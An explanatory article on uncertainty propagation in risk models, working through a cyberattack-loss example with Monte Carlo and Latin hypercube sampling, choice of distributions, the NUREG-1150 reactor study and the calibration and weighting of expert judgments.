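# Propagating Uncertainty Through Risk Models: Sampling, Bounds, Evidence Theory and Chained AI Risk Estimates

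## What goes into a risk model, and what should come out?

A risk model is a formula or diagram that computes a risk from a set of inputs. Nuclear engineers build them to estimate the frequency of core damage, and a small group of researchers now builds them to estimate how much harm criminals could do with the help of AI. Each uncertain input, such as a frequency, a probability or an amount of damage, is called a factor. Propagation means working out how uncertain the factors make the result. Several methods do this, and they can produce very different ranges from the same inputs.

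Risk modelling owes much to the US Reactor Safety Study of 1975. According to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), it was the first large-scale attempt to break the catastrophic failure of a complex system into smaller events, give each a probability and combine them. AI has no settled equivalent of this method. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI calls for "state of the art" risk modelling without defining it, and Jackson and colleagues find no consensus on what the state of the art is.

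There is more agreement on what a risk model should produce. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, described a risk analysis as the answer to three questions: what can happen, how likely it is, and what the consequences would be. They disliked the common formula "risk is probability times consequence", because it gives $1 million for both a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing $1 billion and a certain loss of $1 million, which few people would call the same risk. They proposed a curve showing, for every level of damage, the chance of suffering at least that much. Because the analyst is also unsure where the curve lies, they asked for a family of curves. Paté-Cornell (2025), in *Quantitative Risk Analysis*, likewise treats the result as a probability distribution of losses. She notes that an average may satisfy someone who cares only about averages, but is not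 enough for a decision-maker who gives more weight to the extremes.

### Percentiles, averages and two kinds of uncertainty

Suppose a commuter records how many minutes her bus takes on ten mornings: 22, 23, 24, 24, 25, 25, 27, 28, 32 and 60. The mean, the sum divided by ten, is 29. The median, the midpoint of the sorted times, is 25. Without the 60-minute journey, the mean would drop below 26 and the median would still be 25. Losses often follow the same pattern, with many small ones and a few huge ones, so the mean loss can be far above the median.

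A probability distribution describes her future journeys by assigning a probability to every span of possible times. A journey has a 95% chance of taking no longer than the distribution's 95th percentile, and the median is the 50th percentile. The 90% range runs from the 5th to the 95th percentile. In the long run, 5% of journeys are shorter than this range and 5% are longer.

Even after years of riding the route, she could not know exactly how long tomorrow's bus will take. This is aleatory uncertainty, variation from case to case that more knowledge would not remove. She is also unsure of the long-run average, a fixed quantity that she could estimate better from a hundred mornings than from ten. This is epistemic uncertainty, a lack of knowledge about a fixed quantity or about how the world works. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* (van der Bles, van der Linden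 and colleagues, 2019) describes the first as what we "can't know" and the second as what we "don't know".

Whether an uncertainty counts as epistemic or aleatory depends on who is modelling it. Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009), in *Aleatory or epistemic?*, call an uncertainty epistemic if the modeller sees a way to reduce it by gathering data or refining the model, and aleatory if not. A traffic jam that seemed like bad luck to a commuter might have been predictable to somebody with the city's roadworks calendar.

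Most real factors contain both kinds of uncertainty. Wind is random, but engineers know its long-run pattern only from limited records, as Li, Valdebenito and colleagues point out in *Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty in reliability analysis* (2026). They work through the example of a structure whose strength averages 50 units against an average load of 20, with standard deviations (a measure of typical spread) of 10 and 4. If all four numbers are right, and strength and load follow bell curves, the structure has a 0.27% probability of failure, which is purely aleatory. If the average strength is really 45, the same formula gives about 1%, nearly four times as much, but an engineer who believed the average was 50 would have no warning of this. Kaplan and Garrick used "frequency" for the outcome of repeated trials and "probability" for a state of knowledge, so an analyst who did not know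 a frequency could put a probability distribution over it.

### A running example: yearly losses from cyberattacks

An invented organisation wants to know what cyberattacks will cost it in a year. Its risk model has three factors:

yearly loss = attack attempts × chance of success × damage per success

For each factor it has a low, a middle and a high value.

| Factor | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
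| Attack attempts per year | 20 | 100 | 500 |
| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 0.2% | 1% | 5% |
| Damage per success | $0.2m | $1m | $5m |

The form is standard. Factor Analysis of Information Risk (FAIR), which Jackson and colleagues consider the most mature attempt to quantify cyber risk, splits that risk into the frequency of threat events, vulnerability and the size of the loss. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025), from the French non-profit SaferAI, does much the same for attacks that use AI. It multiplies the frequency of attempts by the probability that the whole chain of events succeeds and by the resulting harm. It breaks the frequency into the number of attackers and the number of attempts each makes, and breaks the probability down by step of the attack.

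Multiplying the middle values gives 100 × 0.01 × $1m, or $1m a year. This calculation uses only three of the nine numbers, so the result doesn't reflect the spread. It would still be $1m if the organisation were almost sure of its inputs, with 90 to 110 attempts, a 0.9% to 1.1% chance of success and $0.9m to $1.1m of damage. It may not be the mean of the possible losses either. Each high value is much farther above the middle value than the low value is below it, which tends to pull the mean upwards, as the jam did for the commuter.

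The product also leaves out luck. Even if 100 attempts, 1% and $1m were exactly right, and attempts succeeded or failed independently, about 37% of years would have no successful attack and about 26% would have two or more. The product, also $1m, is the average annual loss over many such years. The lows and highs describe epistemic uncertainty about the long-run values of the factors. Murray and colleagues likewise use all the randomness in their simulations to represent experts' ignorance about the factors, not the luck of a particular year. They concede that this probably underestimates the total risk where losses are fat-tailed, meaning that rare, enormous losses account for much of the total.

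### What "low" and "high" mean

An expert who gives 500 as her high estimate for the number of attempts may mean that more than 500 is impossible, in which case her low and high estimates are hard limits. Or she may mean that more than 500 is unlikely, with a chance of perhaps one in twenty. Her low and high estimates are then the 5th and 95th percentiles, and the true value has a 10% chance of lying outside them.

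The difference grows with the number of factors. Under the percentile reading, if the three factors are independent, the chance that all three true values lie inside their ranges is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73%, which leaves about a 27% chance that at least one lies outside. The damage could also exceed $5m by any amount, because the table gives no maximum.

Elicitation, the structured questioning of experts for numbers, often deliberately leaves open whether an expert's low and high values are hard limits. For SaferAI's cyber models, Barrett, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, asked nine cybersecurity experts for the "highest and lowest plausible value" of each factor. This approach follows IDEA, an established protocol whose designers found that it reduces overconfidence. In the questions, which Murray and colleagues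 print in full, experts give, in order, the lowest plausible value, the highest, their best guess, and their confidence, from 50% to 100%, that the truth lies between the first two. The low and high values are hard limits only if the expert answers 100%. When the team fits a bounded distribution to an amount, it therefore adjusts the end points until the distribution matches the expert's percentiles, instead of fixing them at the stated low and high.

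The middle value is ambiguous too. It may be a mean, a median or a mode (the single most likely value), and these coincide only when the distribution is symmetrical. Murray and colleagues use the mode. For one step of a ransomware attack, running malicious code on a small company's machines, their baseline for the chance of success has a mode of 50%, a 5th percentile of 20% and a 95th percentile of 90%.

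Propagation methods differ in whether they need an expert's low and high values as percentiles or as hard limits. Monte Carlo simulation and Latin hypercube sampling require a full distribution for each factor, which an analyst can fit to percentiles or within hard limits. Copulas and other dependence models are used with these sampling methods and need the same distributions. Interval calculation takes only hard limits. Probability boxes can use percentiles, hard limits or both. Dempster–Shafer theory attaches weights to intervals, so a 90% range can enter with a weight of 0.9 if somebody also decides where the remaining 0.1 may lie. Possibility theory usually treats the low and high values as hard limits. An analyst who feeds percentiles into a method built for hard limits rules out values that the expert considered possible.

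### Two tests of a range

Whatever the method, a range is misleading if it leaves out answers that the stated evidence allows. If the nine numbers are hard limits and nobody knows how the factors move together, all three could be at their highest at once, which gives 500 × 0.05 × $5m, or $125m a year. A method whose range stops at a tenth of that relies on an assumption that isn't in the table, perhaps that middling values are likelier than extreme ones, or that the three factors are unrelated. That assumption may be sensible, but it should be stated with the rest of the evidence.

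The other test is coverage, which is how often the ranges a method produces contain the true value. If an analyst makes 90% ranges for a hundred quantities and ninety of them contain the true value, the coverage is 90%, as it should be. Coverage describes a method over many uses and can't be determined from a single range. Even scientists confuse a method's coverage with a property of a single range, according to Science News' *Scientists' grasp of confidence intervals doesn't inspire confidence*.

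A range can pass the first test and fail the second, because the evidence behind it may come from overconfident people, and correct arithmetic afterwards does not fix that. McKenzie, Liersch and Yaniv report in *Overconfidence in interval estimates* that people's 90% ranges typically contain the truth only about half the time. In their experiment, information technology professionals and students answered questions about the IT industry and about the students' own university, and experts and novices were about equally overconfident. Soll and Klayman (2004), in an earlier paper also called *Overconfidence in interval estimates*, found that ranges were sometimes only 40% as wide as they needed to be. If each of the three ranges in the running example had a 50% chance of containing the truth, and the misses were independent, all three would contain it about 13% of the time, compared with 73%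 if they were true 90% ranges.

Coverage is also easy to fake. *The case for overconfidence is overstated*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a hypothetical forecaster who scores exactly 90% over ten questions by answering "between 0 and ∞" nine times and something absurd once. A more basic problem for AI risk is that little data exists on harm that can be traced to AI systems, as Murray and colleagues note, so researchers can rarely check a model's ranges against what happened. They can still test experts on questions with known answers, or test a method on simulated cases where they set the truth themselves. Both are worth doing, but neither shows that a particular AI risk model has its claimed coverage.

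### Where the errors come from

Suppose one egg in a thousand has a double yolk. Multiplying the chances for six eggs gives a probability of one in a billion billion that a box of six contains only double-yolkers. Anyone who opens such a box should doubt the calculation before putting it down to luck. Understanding Uncertainty's *Uncertainty in Science* uses double-yolkers to show what can go wrong. Some flocks lay far more of them than others, so the one-in-a-thousand figure may be wrong for this box. Eggs in a box also tend to come from the same source, so finding one double yolk raises the chance that the next egg has one too. And if the shop sells boxes of double-yolkers on purpose, the formula describes the wrong process, and correcting the one-in-a-thousand figure won't fix it.

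Those are errors in an input value, in dependence and in model structure, and the cyberattack example could contain all three. The estimate of damage per success may be too low. Attackers may make more attempts when success is more likely, a link that Murray and colleagues expect in reality but leave out of their own models. The structure is also a problem, because a formula with one fixed chance of success cannot represent attackers who learn. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes phishing attackers whose first hundred failures shape the hundred-and-first attempt.

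The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Guidance on the Treatment of Uncertainties Associated with PRAs in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking* (Drouin, Gilbertson and colleagues, 2017) divides epistemic uncertainty slightly differently, into parameter, model and completeness uncertainty. Completeness uncertainty concerns what the analysis leaves out. Such divisions are useful in practice because the remedies differ. More data will usually reduce uncertainty about an input value. Touzet and colleagues contrast this with error from the model's simplified form, which remains however much data the analyst collects.

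## How do Monte Carlo and Latin hypercube sampling produce a range?

Monte Carlo simulation runs a risk model thousands of times with randomly drawn values for the factors, and the spread of the results shows how uncertain the output is. Touzet and colleagues list it among the techniques they want to adapt to AI risk. Latin hypercube sampling is a variant that spaces the draws more evenly, so an analyst often needs fewer runs.

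### Monte Carlo, step by step

Monte Carlo simulation needs a full distribution for each factor, and the nine numbers in the cyberattack example aren't enough to define one. Suppose, then, that the lows and highs are 5th and 95th percentiles, and that the factors are independent and lognormally distributed. A quantity is lognormal if its logarithm follows a bell curve. It is never negative and has a long tail of high values, and its 5th and 95th percentiles differ from the median by the same ratio. That fits the example, where every high is five times the middle value and every low is a fifth of it. The fit isn't perfect, since about one draw in 800,000 would put the chance of success above 100%.

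For each factor, the computer picks a random number between 0 and 1 and reads it as a percentile. Say it picks 0.80, 0.30 and 0.90. The 80th percentile of attempts is 228, the 30th percentile of the chance of success is 0.6%, and the 90th percentile of damage is $3.5m. Multiplying them gives a loss of $4.8m. The computer stores this result and starts again with three new random numbers.

After 10,000 runs it sorts the losses from smallest to largest. The 500th loss is an estimate of the 5th percentile, the 5,000th of the median and the 9,500th of the 95th percentile. The average of all the losses estimates the mean, and the share of them above $25m estimates the chance of a loss that large. With more and more runs, the estimates settle at these values:

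| Output | Value |
|---|---|
| Median yearly loss | $1m |
| Mean yearly loss | about $4.2m |
| 90% range | about $62,000 to $16.2m |
| Chance of a loss above $25m | about 2.9% |

This example is simple enough to check by algebra. Logarithms turn multiplication into addition, so the logarithm of the loss is the sum of the logarithms of the three factors. Each of those logarithms follows a bell curve. Because they are independent, their sum also follows a bell curve, and its variance (the square of the standard deviation) is the sum of their variances.

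Each factor's 95th percentile is five times its median, so on a natural-log scale it lies ln 5, or 1.609, above the median. The 95th percentile of a normal distribution is 1.645 standard deviations above the median, so the logarithm of each factor has a standard deviation of 1.609 / 1.645 = 0.978 and a variance of 0.957. The variances of the three factors add up to 2.872, so the logarithm of the loss has a standard deviation of √2.872 = 1.695.

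The other figures follow from those two numbers. On a logarithmic scale, the 95th percentile of the loss is 1.645 × 1.695, or 2.788, above the median, so it is 16.2 times the median. The 5th percentile is the median divided by 16.2. The mean of a lognormal quantity is its median times e raised to half the variance of its logarithm, so the mean loss is e^1.436, or 4.2, times the median. A loss of $25m is 1.90 standard deviations above the median on the logarithmic scale, and 2.9% of a bell curve lies beyond that point.

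The 90% range is much narrower than the span from $8,000, the product of the three lows, to $125m, the product of the three highs. In most draws, an extreme value of one factor is combined with more ordinary values of the others. Because variances add on a log scale, three equally uncertain factors have a combined standard deviation √3 times that of one factor, not three times. The range therefore extends by a factor of 5^√3 (16.2) in each direction instead of 5³ (125). This narrowing depends on the factors being independent.

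The mean is also much higher than a typical draw. About 80% of the draws are below it, and the 2.9% of draws above $25m contribute about 42% of it.

### Sampling error

Another 10,000 draws would give slightly different answers. The typical size of this variation is the standard error, and for an estimated probability it is

√(p(1 − p) / N)

where p is the true probability and N is the number of independent draws. With p at 2.9% and N at 10,000, the standard error is √(0.029 × 0.971 / 10,000), or about 0.17 percentage points. About 95% of such simulations would put the chance of a loss above $25m between roughly 2.5% and 3.2%.

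Halving the standard error takes four times as many draws, because N is under a square root. The formula does not include the number of factors, so a model with a hundred factors needs no more draws than a model with three to estimate the same probability with the same standard error, although each run may take longer.

Rare events are harder to estimate because few draws produce them. In 10,000 draws, about 290 losses will exceed $25m, give or take 17 (6%), but only about 22 will exceed $125m, give or take 5 (more than 20%). Estimating a one-in-a-million probability to within 10% would take about 100 million draws. The mean and the upper percentiles also depend on this thinly sampled tail. With 10,000 draws, the standard error is about $0.17m for the mean and $0.6m for the 95th percentile.

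### Latin hypercube sampling

Random draws clump. If a computer draws five values of a factor at random, there is less than a 4% chance that each falls in a different fifth of the distribution. Latin hypercube sampling guarantees it. The analyst divides each factor's distribution into as many strata as there will be runs, all with the same probability, and draws one value from each stratum. The computer then shuffles each factor's values and combines them into runs. (A controlled shuffle can also give the factors a chosen correlation.)

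Here is a Latin hypercube sample of five runs for the cyberattack model, with each value's stratum in brackets. For simplicity, each value is the midpoint of its stratum (the 10th, 30th, 50th, 70th or 90th percentile).

| Run | Attempts | Chance of success | Damage per success | Yearly loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 (3) | 3.5% (5) | $0.60m (2) | $2.1m |
| 2 | 29 (1) | 0.60% (2) | $1.67m (4) | $0.29m |
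| 3 | 350 (5) | 1.0% (3) | $0.29m (1) | $1.0m |
| 4 | 60 (2) | 1.67% (4) | $3.5m (5) | $3.5m |
| 5 | 167 (4) | 0.29% (1) | $1.0m (3) | $0.48m |

The sample takes one value from each of the five strata of every factor. A different shuffle would change the five losses but not their product, because the same fifteen values go into it. The average logarithm of the loss is therefore exactly right whatever the shuffle. The ordinary average changes with the shuffle because it depends on which large values are multiplied together. In this sample it is about $1.5m, far below the true mean of $4.2m.

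McKay, Beckman and Conover (1979, reprinted 2000), in *A Comparison of Three Methods for Selecting Values of Input Variables*, tested Latin hypercube sampling on a reactor safety problem. Their computer code simulated a water-filled pipe that ruptures and loses pressure over 20 milliseconds. It had four uncertain inputs, including the roughness of the pipe and the number of bubbles in the water. They estimated the average pressure from 16 runs and repeated this 50 times for each sampling method. With Latin hypercube sampling, the standard deviation of the estimates was roughly a quarter as large as with random sampling. Random sampling would have needed about 16 times as many runs to do as well, which mattered because the whole comparison took seven hours of computer time.

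They also proved that Latin hypercube sampling estimates the output's mean and distribution function at least as well as random sampling does, provided the output only rises or only falls as each input increases. The cyberattack model meets this condition because more attempts, a higher chance of success or more damage always means a larger loss.

### Which estimates improve most

The size of the gain depends on how nearly additive the model is, as Stein (1987) showed in *Large Sample Properties of Simulations Using Latin Hypercube Sampling*. A function is additive if it is a constant plus a separate contribution from each factor. It has an interaction if the effect of one factor depends on the value of another. For large samples, Latin hypercube sampling removes the additive part of the variance and leaves the interactions:

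variance of the estimate ≈ (total variance − variance due to single factors) / N

In *Latin hypercube sampling to reduce the variance in Monte Carlo integration*, Boschini and Gerosa (2026) illustrate two extreme cases with functions of eight inputs. Latin hypercube sampling greatly reduced the variance for an additive function, but it did no better than plain Monte Carlo for a function made up only of interactions between pairs of inputs.

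The cyberattack model lies in between, and the gain depends on what the analyst wants to estimate. Stein's formula gives the following results for the model.

| Quantity to estimate | Additive share of variance | Reduction in standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a loss above $1m | 65% | 41% |
| Mean loss | 29% | 16% |
| Chance of a loss above $25m | 27% | 14% |
| Chance of a loss above $125m | 8% | 4% |

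Latin hypercube sampling helps least with estimating the rarest losses. A loss above $125m usually requires high values of several factors in the same run. The method samples every factor's top stratum, but it pairs values at random, so those high values may not occur in the same run.

Boschini and Gerosa ran into the same problem when estimating what fraction of merging black holes a network of detectors would detect, using a model with 15 parameters. Only 1.7% of the output variance was additive, and nearly 86% came from interactions among three or more parameters. With about a million draws, the variance of the estimate under Latin hypercube sampling was 0.96 times that under plain Monte Carlo. A design that also spreads the draws evenly over every pair of parameters lowered the ratio to 0.89, but neither reduction was statistically significant. Sampling designs newer than the Latin hypercube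 also have trouble with heavy tails. *LAT* (2026) compares several of them and includes a 30-input function with a heavy right tail that no method could resolve with the number of draws available.

Still, Latin hypercube sampling is a safe choice, because its variance with n runs is never more than that of plain Monte Carlo with n − 1 runs (Owen, 1998, *Monte Carlo Extension of Quasi-Monte Carlo*). With 200 runs, its variance is at most about half a percent higher than that of plain Monte Carlo with the same number of runs. The main practical drawback is that the analyst has to fix the number of runs in advance, because adding a few more later generally upsets the even spacing.

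### The reactor study NUREG-1150

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) used Latin hypercube sampling in NUREG-1150, its 1990 study of severe accidents at five nuclear power plants. *Evaluation of Severe Accident Risks* (Gorham, Breeding and colleagues, 1993) describes the method. The team had first tried running the analysis with all-optimistic, all-central and all-pessimistic assumptions, but made little use of the results because compounding the optimistic or the pessimistic assumptions gave extreme bounds. The $8,000 and $125m in the cyberattack example come from the same kind of compounding.

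Monte Carlo methods suited the study better than methods that approximate the model with a smooth function, which tend to hide abrupt jumps in the model's behaviour. Monte Carlo methods could handle these jumps, as well as wide ranges and correlated inputs. Each plant had more than 100 uncertain parameters, many with distributions from expert panels. The team ran the full analysis 200 times each for Surry, Sequoyah and Peach Bottom, 250 times for Grand Gulf and 150 times for Zion. A later NRC analysis of a single type of accident at a plant like Peach Bottom generated more than 800 variations.

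The NRC's *An Example Risk Calculation* follows one of the 200 Surry runs, Observation 4. In one of its accidents, the plant loses outside power, two diesel generators fail to start, a relief valve sticks open and the operators don't open a valve to a reserve water tank. The frequency of this accident is the frequency of losing outside power multiplied by eight probabilities for what follows, or about 3.4 per hundred million years of operation. The cyberattack model starts with the same kind of calculation, a frequency times a probability. The wider group that includes this accident had a frequency of 4.8 per ten million years in Observation 4, a tenth of its average over all 200 runs.

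Two hundred runs are enough to estimate the middle of a distribution but not its far tail, because only ten results lie above the 95th percentile. In the cyberattack example, the upper end of the 90% range, $16.2m, would have a standard error of about $4m with 200 random draws.

### Two-loop sampling

The cyberattack simulation so far leaves out random variation from year to year, so its 90% range describes only the long-run average loss. Two-loop sampling adds that variation and keeps it separate from uncertainty about the factors' true values.

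The outer loop draws the quantities that are fixed but unknown, here the number of attempts, the chance of success and the damage per success. The inner loop holds those values constant and simulates many possible years, in which each attempt succeeds or fails at random. Each outer draw gives a separate curve showing the chance of losing at least any given amount in a year. The table shows two points on each of three such curves, assuming attempts succeed or fail independently.

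| Outer draw | Average yearly loss | Chance of losing $1m or more in a year | Chance of losing $5m or more in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 attempts, 0.5%, $0.5m | $0.125m | 2.6% | practically zero |
| 100 attempts, 1%, $1m | $1m | 63% | 0.3% |
| 200 attempts, 2%, $2m | $8m | 98% | 76% |

The percentages in each row reflect luck under one set of assumptions about the factors. The differences between rows come from not knowing which set is right. Across all the outer draws, the chance of at least one successful attack in a year has a 90% range from about 10% to more than 99.9%.

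Averaging the curves into one is often enough for someone who needs a single probability, but the average doesn't show how far the curves disagree. An average probability of 50% for a large loss could mean that every curve gives about 50%, or that half give nearly zero and half nearly 100%.

NUREG-1150 produced a family of curves like this for each plant, the form of result that Kaplan and Garrick had called for. The weather at the time of an accident is random, so Gorham and colleagues calculated the consequences for many kinds of weather within each run. A particular containment building fails at a fixed pressure, but nobody can measure it without destroying the building, so each run used a single value drawn from the experts' distribution. But experts often disagreed about whether a phenomenon was random or merely unknown.

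### What more draws cannot fix

Gorham and colleagues accounted for uncertainty in the weather, but otherwise treated the model of an accident's consequences outside the plant as if it were exactly right. Running the analysis 20,000 times instead of 200 would have made the curves smoother, but the results would still have left out the rest of that model's uncertainty.

More draws wouldn't correct a badly chosen distribution either. With ten million draws, the standard error of the 2.9% chance of a loss above $25m would fall to about 0.005 percentage points, but the 2.9% assumes that the experts' lows and highs really are 5th and 95th percentiles. If their ranges contained the truth only half the time, as McKenzie and colleagues found to be typical, the lows and highs would be closer to the 25th and 75th percentiles. With the same lognormal shape and independence assumption, the 90% range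 for the yearly loss would then run from about $1,100 to about $900m. A simulation would converge under either reading of the experts' numbers, and its output wouldn't show which reading was right.

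## Which distribution should represent an input with almost no data?

The lognormal curves in the cyberattack simulation were only one possible choice. Damage per success, for example, had a low of $0.2m, a middle of $1m and a high of $5m. Five common families of distribution give quite different probabilities from those three numbers.

| Family | Numbers it uses | Mean | Chance above $4m | Chance above $5m |
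|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | Low and high, as hard limits | $2.6m | 21% | 0 |
| Triangular | All three, with the middle as the mode | $2.07m | 5% | 0 |
| PERT | All three, with the middle as the mode | $1.53m | 0.3% | 0 |
| Log-uniform | Low and high, as hard limits | $1.49m | 7% | 0 |
| Lognormal | Middle as the median, and one percentile | $1.61m | 8% | 5% |

A uniform distribution makes every dollar amount between the limits equally likely, so the chance of damage above $4m is about 21%. A triangular distribution rises in a straight line from the low value to the mode, then falls in a straight line to the high value. PERT, a smooth curve from project planning, concentrates more probability around the mode. A log-uniform distribution makes equal ratios equally likely, so damage between $0.2m and $0.4m has the same probability as damage between $2m and $4m. The median and one percentile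 determine the lognormal's two parameters, and in this example the third number happens to fit the resulting curve.

Multiplying the three factors widens the gaps between the distributions' results. If the analyst uses the same family for all three factors and treats the factors as independent, the mean yearly loss is $17.6m with uniform distributions, $8.8m with triangular, $4.2m with lognormal and $3.3m with log-uniform. The chance of a yearly loss above $25m is 25%, 5.8%, 2.9% and 2.1% respectively.

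Part of this disagreement is about what the expert meant, which the analyst can ask her. If $0.2m and $5m are 5th and 95th percentiles, the distribution can't be uniform, because a uniform one would have to start at about minus $67,000 and its median would be $2.6m instead of $1m. Several other shapes would still be possible.

### The case for each family

The usual argument for the uniform distribution is the principle of indifference, which gives possibilities equal probabilities when there is no reason to think one more likely than another. This works for dice, but for continuous quantities the answer depends on the scale. For example, a success rate between 0.2% and 5% is equivalent to one success in every 20 to 500 attempts. An analyst who assigns a uniform distribution to the success rate gives an 83% chance that it is above 1%, while one who assigns a uniform distribution to the number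 of attempts per success gives a 17% chance.

The log-uniform distribution gives 50% either way, and switching from dollars to euros doesn't affect it. That makes it a reasonable default for positive quantities that could span orders of magnitude, but it is sensitive to the lower limit. Cutting the smallest possible damage from $0.2m to $200 reduces the chance of damage above $4m from 7% to 2%. For probabilities near 100%, the result also depends on whether the analyst applies the distribution to the success rate or the failure rate. If an attacker's chance of success is between 50% and 99%, the probability that it exceeds 90% is 14% with a log-uniform distribution over the success rate and 59% with one over the failure rate.

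Maximum entropy generalises the principle of indifference. The analyst lists what she knows and, among the distributions p(x) that fit it, picks the one with the largest entropy, −∫ p(x) ln p(x) dx. Roughly, this is the most spread-out distribution that fits the facts. If she knows only two limits, the result is uniform. If she knows only a mean and a standard deviation, it is a bell curve. If she knows only the limits and three percentiles, it is a histogram with flat steps between the percentiles. For the damage factor, the step from $1m to $5m holds 45% of the probability, so the chance of damage above $4m is a quarter of that plus the 5% above $5m, or about 16%.

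The result still depends on the scale. If the analyst spreads probability evenly over the logarithm of damage within each step, the 16% becomes 11%. *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) describes software that offers both versions and extends the span of all the experts' numbers by 10% at each end. With this one expert and the ordinary scale, the top 5% of damages would lie between $5m and $5.48m, a range too narrow to represent ignorance.

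A beta distribution suits a probability because it can't produce values outside 0 to 1. PERT is a beta distribution stretched to fit other limits, with a mean of (low + 4 × mode + high)/6. SaferAI uses both in its cyber models. The weight of 4 is a convention, but it can make high values much less likely. With $5m as a hard limit, PERT gives damage above $4m about a sixteenth of the probability that a triangular distribution with the same three numbers does.

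A lognormal distribution suits a quantity that is a product of other quantities. For example, damage might be the number of machines hit times the hours they are down times the cost per hour. The logarithm of a product of many independent factors tends towards a normal distribution. This approximation is better in the middle of the distribution than in the tails, and it fails if one factor dominates.

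For the largest losses, many risk analysts prefer a family with a heavier tail, such as the Pareto distribution, in which the chance of exceeding x falls as a power of x. Suppose damage is lognormal up to $5m and follows this formula beyond it:

chance of damage above x = 0.05 × ($5m / x)^α

With α at 1.5, the chance of damage above $50m is about 1 in 630, compared with 1 in 31,000 for the plain lognormal, and the mean rises from $1.61m to $1.96m. With α at 1.1 the mean is about $4m, and with α at 1 or less it is infinite. All these distributions have the same 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles, so an expert who gives only those three says almost nothing about how large the mean could be. Murray and colleagues recommend modelling tail risks separately.

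### How often do experts' ranges contain the truth?

A well-chosen distribution family can't fix a range that is too narrow, and even physicists give such ranges. In *Assessing Uncertainty in Physical Constants*, Henrion and Fischhoff (1986, republished online 2012) studied past measurements of constants such as the speed of light. They counted how often a new result lay more than 2.3 reported standard deviations from an old one. This should happen about 2% of the time if the old error bars were right and errors followed a bell curve. But newer, more precise results often fell outside the older error bars.

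Much of the evidence on experts in applied fields comes from a method that Roger Cooke developed. Experts give their 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles for the quantities of interest and for a set of test questions from their own field, usually about ten. The experts don't know the answers to the test questions, but the analysts do or soon will. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) covers 49 such studies, with 530 experts and 580 test questions. For about three-quarters of the experts, a standard test at the 5% level would reject the hypothesis that their percentiles were accurate.

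In one of those studies, a 2018 study about ice sheets, 20 experts answered 16 test questions. Nane and Cooke (2024), in *Scoring rules and performance, new analysis of expert judgment data*, report where the true value fell in each expert's distribution for each question. The 90% ranges contained the true value in 54% to 60% of the 320 cases, depending on how one counts values that round to the edge of a range. That is close to the 50% that McKenzie and colleagues called typical. The experts differed a lot. One expert's ranges contained the true value for at least 14 of the 16 questions, and another's for at most 4.

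Friedman (2025), in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, found overwhelming overconfidence in more than 60,000 judgments by national security officials from over forty NATO allies and partners. Changing how the questions are asked can reduce overconfidence. *How To Survey Confidence*, on Overcoming Bias, quotes a study of a four-step question format, also used by SaferAI, that ends by asking how confident the expert is. Ranges that should have contained the truth 80% of the time did so 68% of the time, which the researchers considered a substantial improvement on earlier results.

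### Weighting experts by their record

Cooke's remedy is to give more weight to experts who do well on the test questions. Each expert gets a score for statistical accuracy and another for informativeness, which is higher for more concentrated distributions. An expert's weight is proportional to the product of the two scores, and experts whose accuracy score falls below a cutoff get no weight.

The accuracy score compares where the true values fell with where they should have fallen. Out of ten true values, an accurate expert should expect 0.5 below the 5th percentile, 4.5 between the 5th and the median, 4.5 between the median and the 95th, and 0.5 above the 95th. The score is the probability that an accurate expert would do at least this badly by chance, using a chi-square approximation. An expert whose actual counts are 0, 5, 4 and 1 scores 0.68. An expert whose counts are 2, 3, 2 and 3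 has half the true values outside the 90% ranges and scores 0.014. The second expert would need to be about fifty times as informative as the first to get the same weight, and informativeness varies far less than that.

The analyst then averages the experts' distributions using these weights. Averaging their percentiles instead is a common but bad shortcut. Suppose one expert's 90% range is 0 to 1 and another's is 10 to 11. Averaging the end points gives 5 to 6, which overlaps with neither range. Averaging the distributions still gives probability to both ranges. Colson and Cooke report that in 18 of 33 studies, the hypothesis that averaged percentiles are statistically accurate would be rejected at the 5% level.

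Testing the weights on the questions that set them would prove little, so Colson and Cooke calculated weights from 80% of the test questions in each study and scored the result on the rest, repeating this for every possible split. Performance weights had a higher combined score than equal weights in 26 of 33 studies, and in 42 of 49 when Cooke and colleagues extended the analysis. But the advantage came from narrower ranges. Average statistical accuracy on the held-out questions was 0.43 with performance weights and 0.54 with equal weights. Cooke and colleagues consider this loss of accuracy modest given the extra information, but an analyst who cares mostly about coverage might prefer equal weights.

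Other researchers have found less support for performance weights. Colson and Cooke recount that Robert Clemen left out one test question at a time and found that performance weights did better in only 9 of 14 studies, which could easily be chance. Lin and Cheng twice applied the same approach to larger collections of studies, and found a significant advantage the first time but not the second.

Cooke replies that leaving out one question biases the test against performance weights. Suppose one expert gives a coin an 80% chance of heads and another gives it 20%. After equal numbers of heads and tails, they deserve equal weight, and their combined forecast is 50%. Remove one tail and the first expert appears four times as good, so the combined forecast for the missing tail drops to 32%. This is a fair objection to leave-one-out tests, but it doesn't show that performance weights would have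 won a better test.

Another criticism is that the weights may reward luck. Lin and Wang (2008), in *Expert Overconfidence in Probability Interval Estimations*, found that experts varied less than questions did, and concluded that screening experts with test questions might achieve little. Nane and Cooke's figures for the ice sheet study seem consistent with this. Differences between questions explained 55% of the variance in where the true values fell, while differences between experts explained under 2%. But the second figure compares only the experts' averages, and an expert whose true values land at both extremes can have the same average as one whose ranges are accurate.

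Cooke and colleagues tested the luck explanation by shuffling answers among the experts in each panel 1,000 times. If the experts were interchangeable, the real panel's average accuracy should have exceeded the 95th percentile of the shuffled panels in two or three of the 49 studies, but it did so in 20. So skill differs in most panels, but ten or sixteen questions measure it poorly. In the ice sheet study, eight experts received weight on at least one of the possible sets of 13 questions, and for seven of them that weight ranged from zero to 100% depending on the set.

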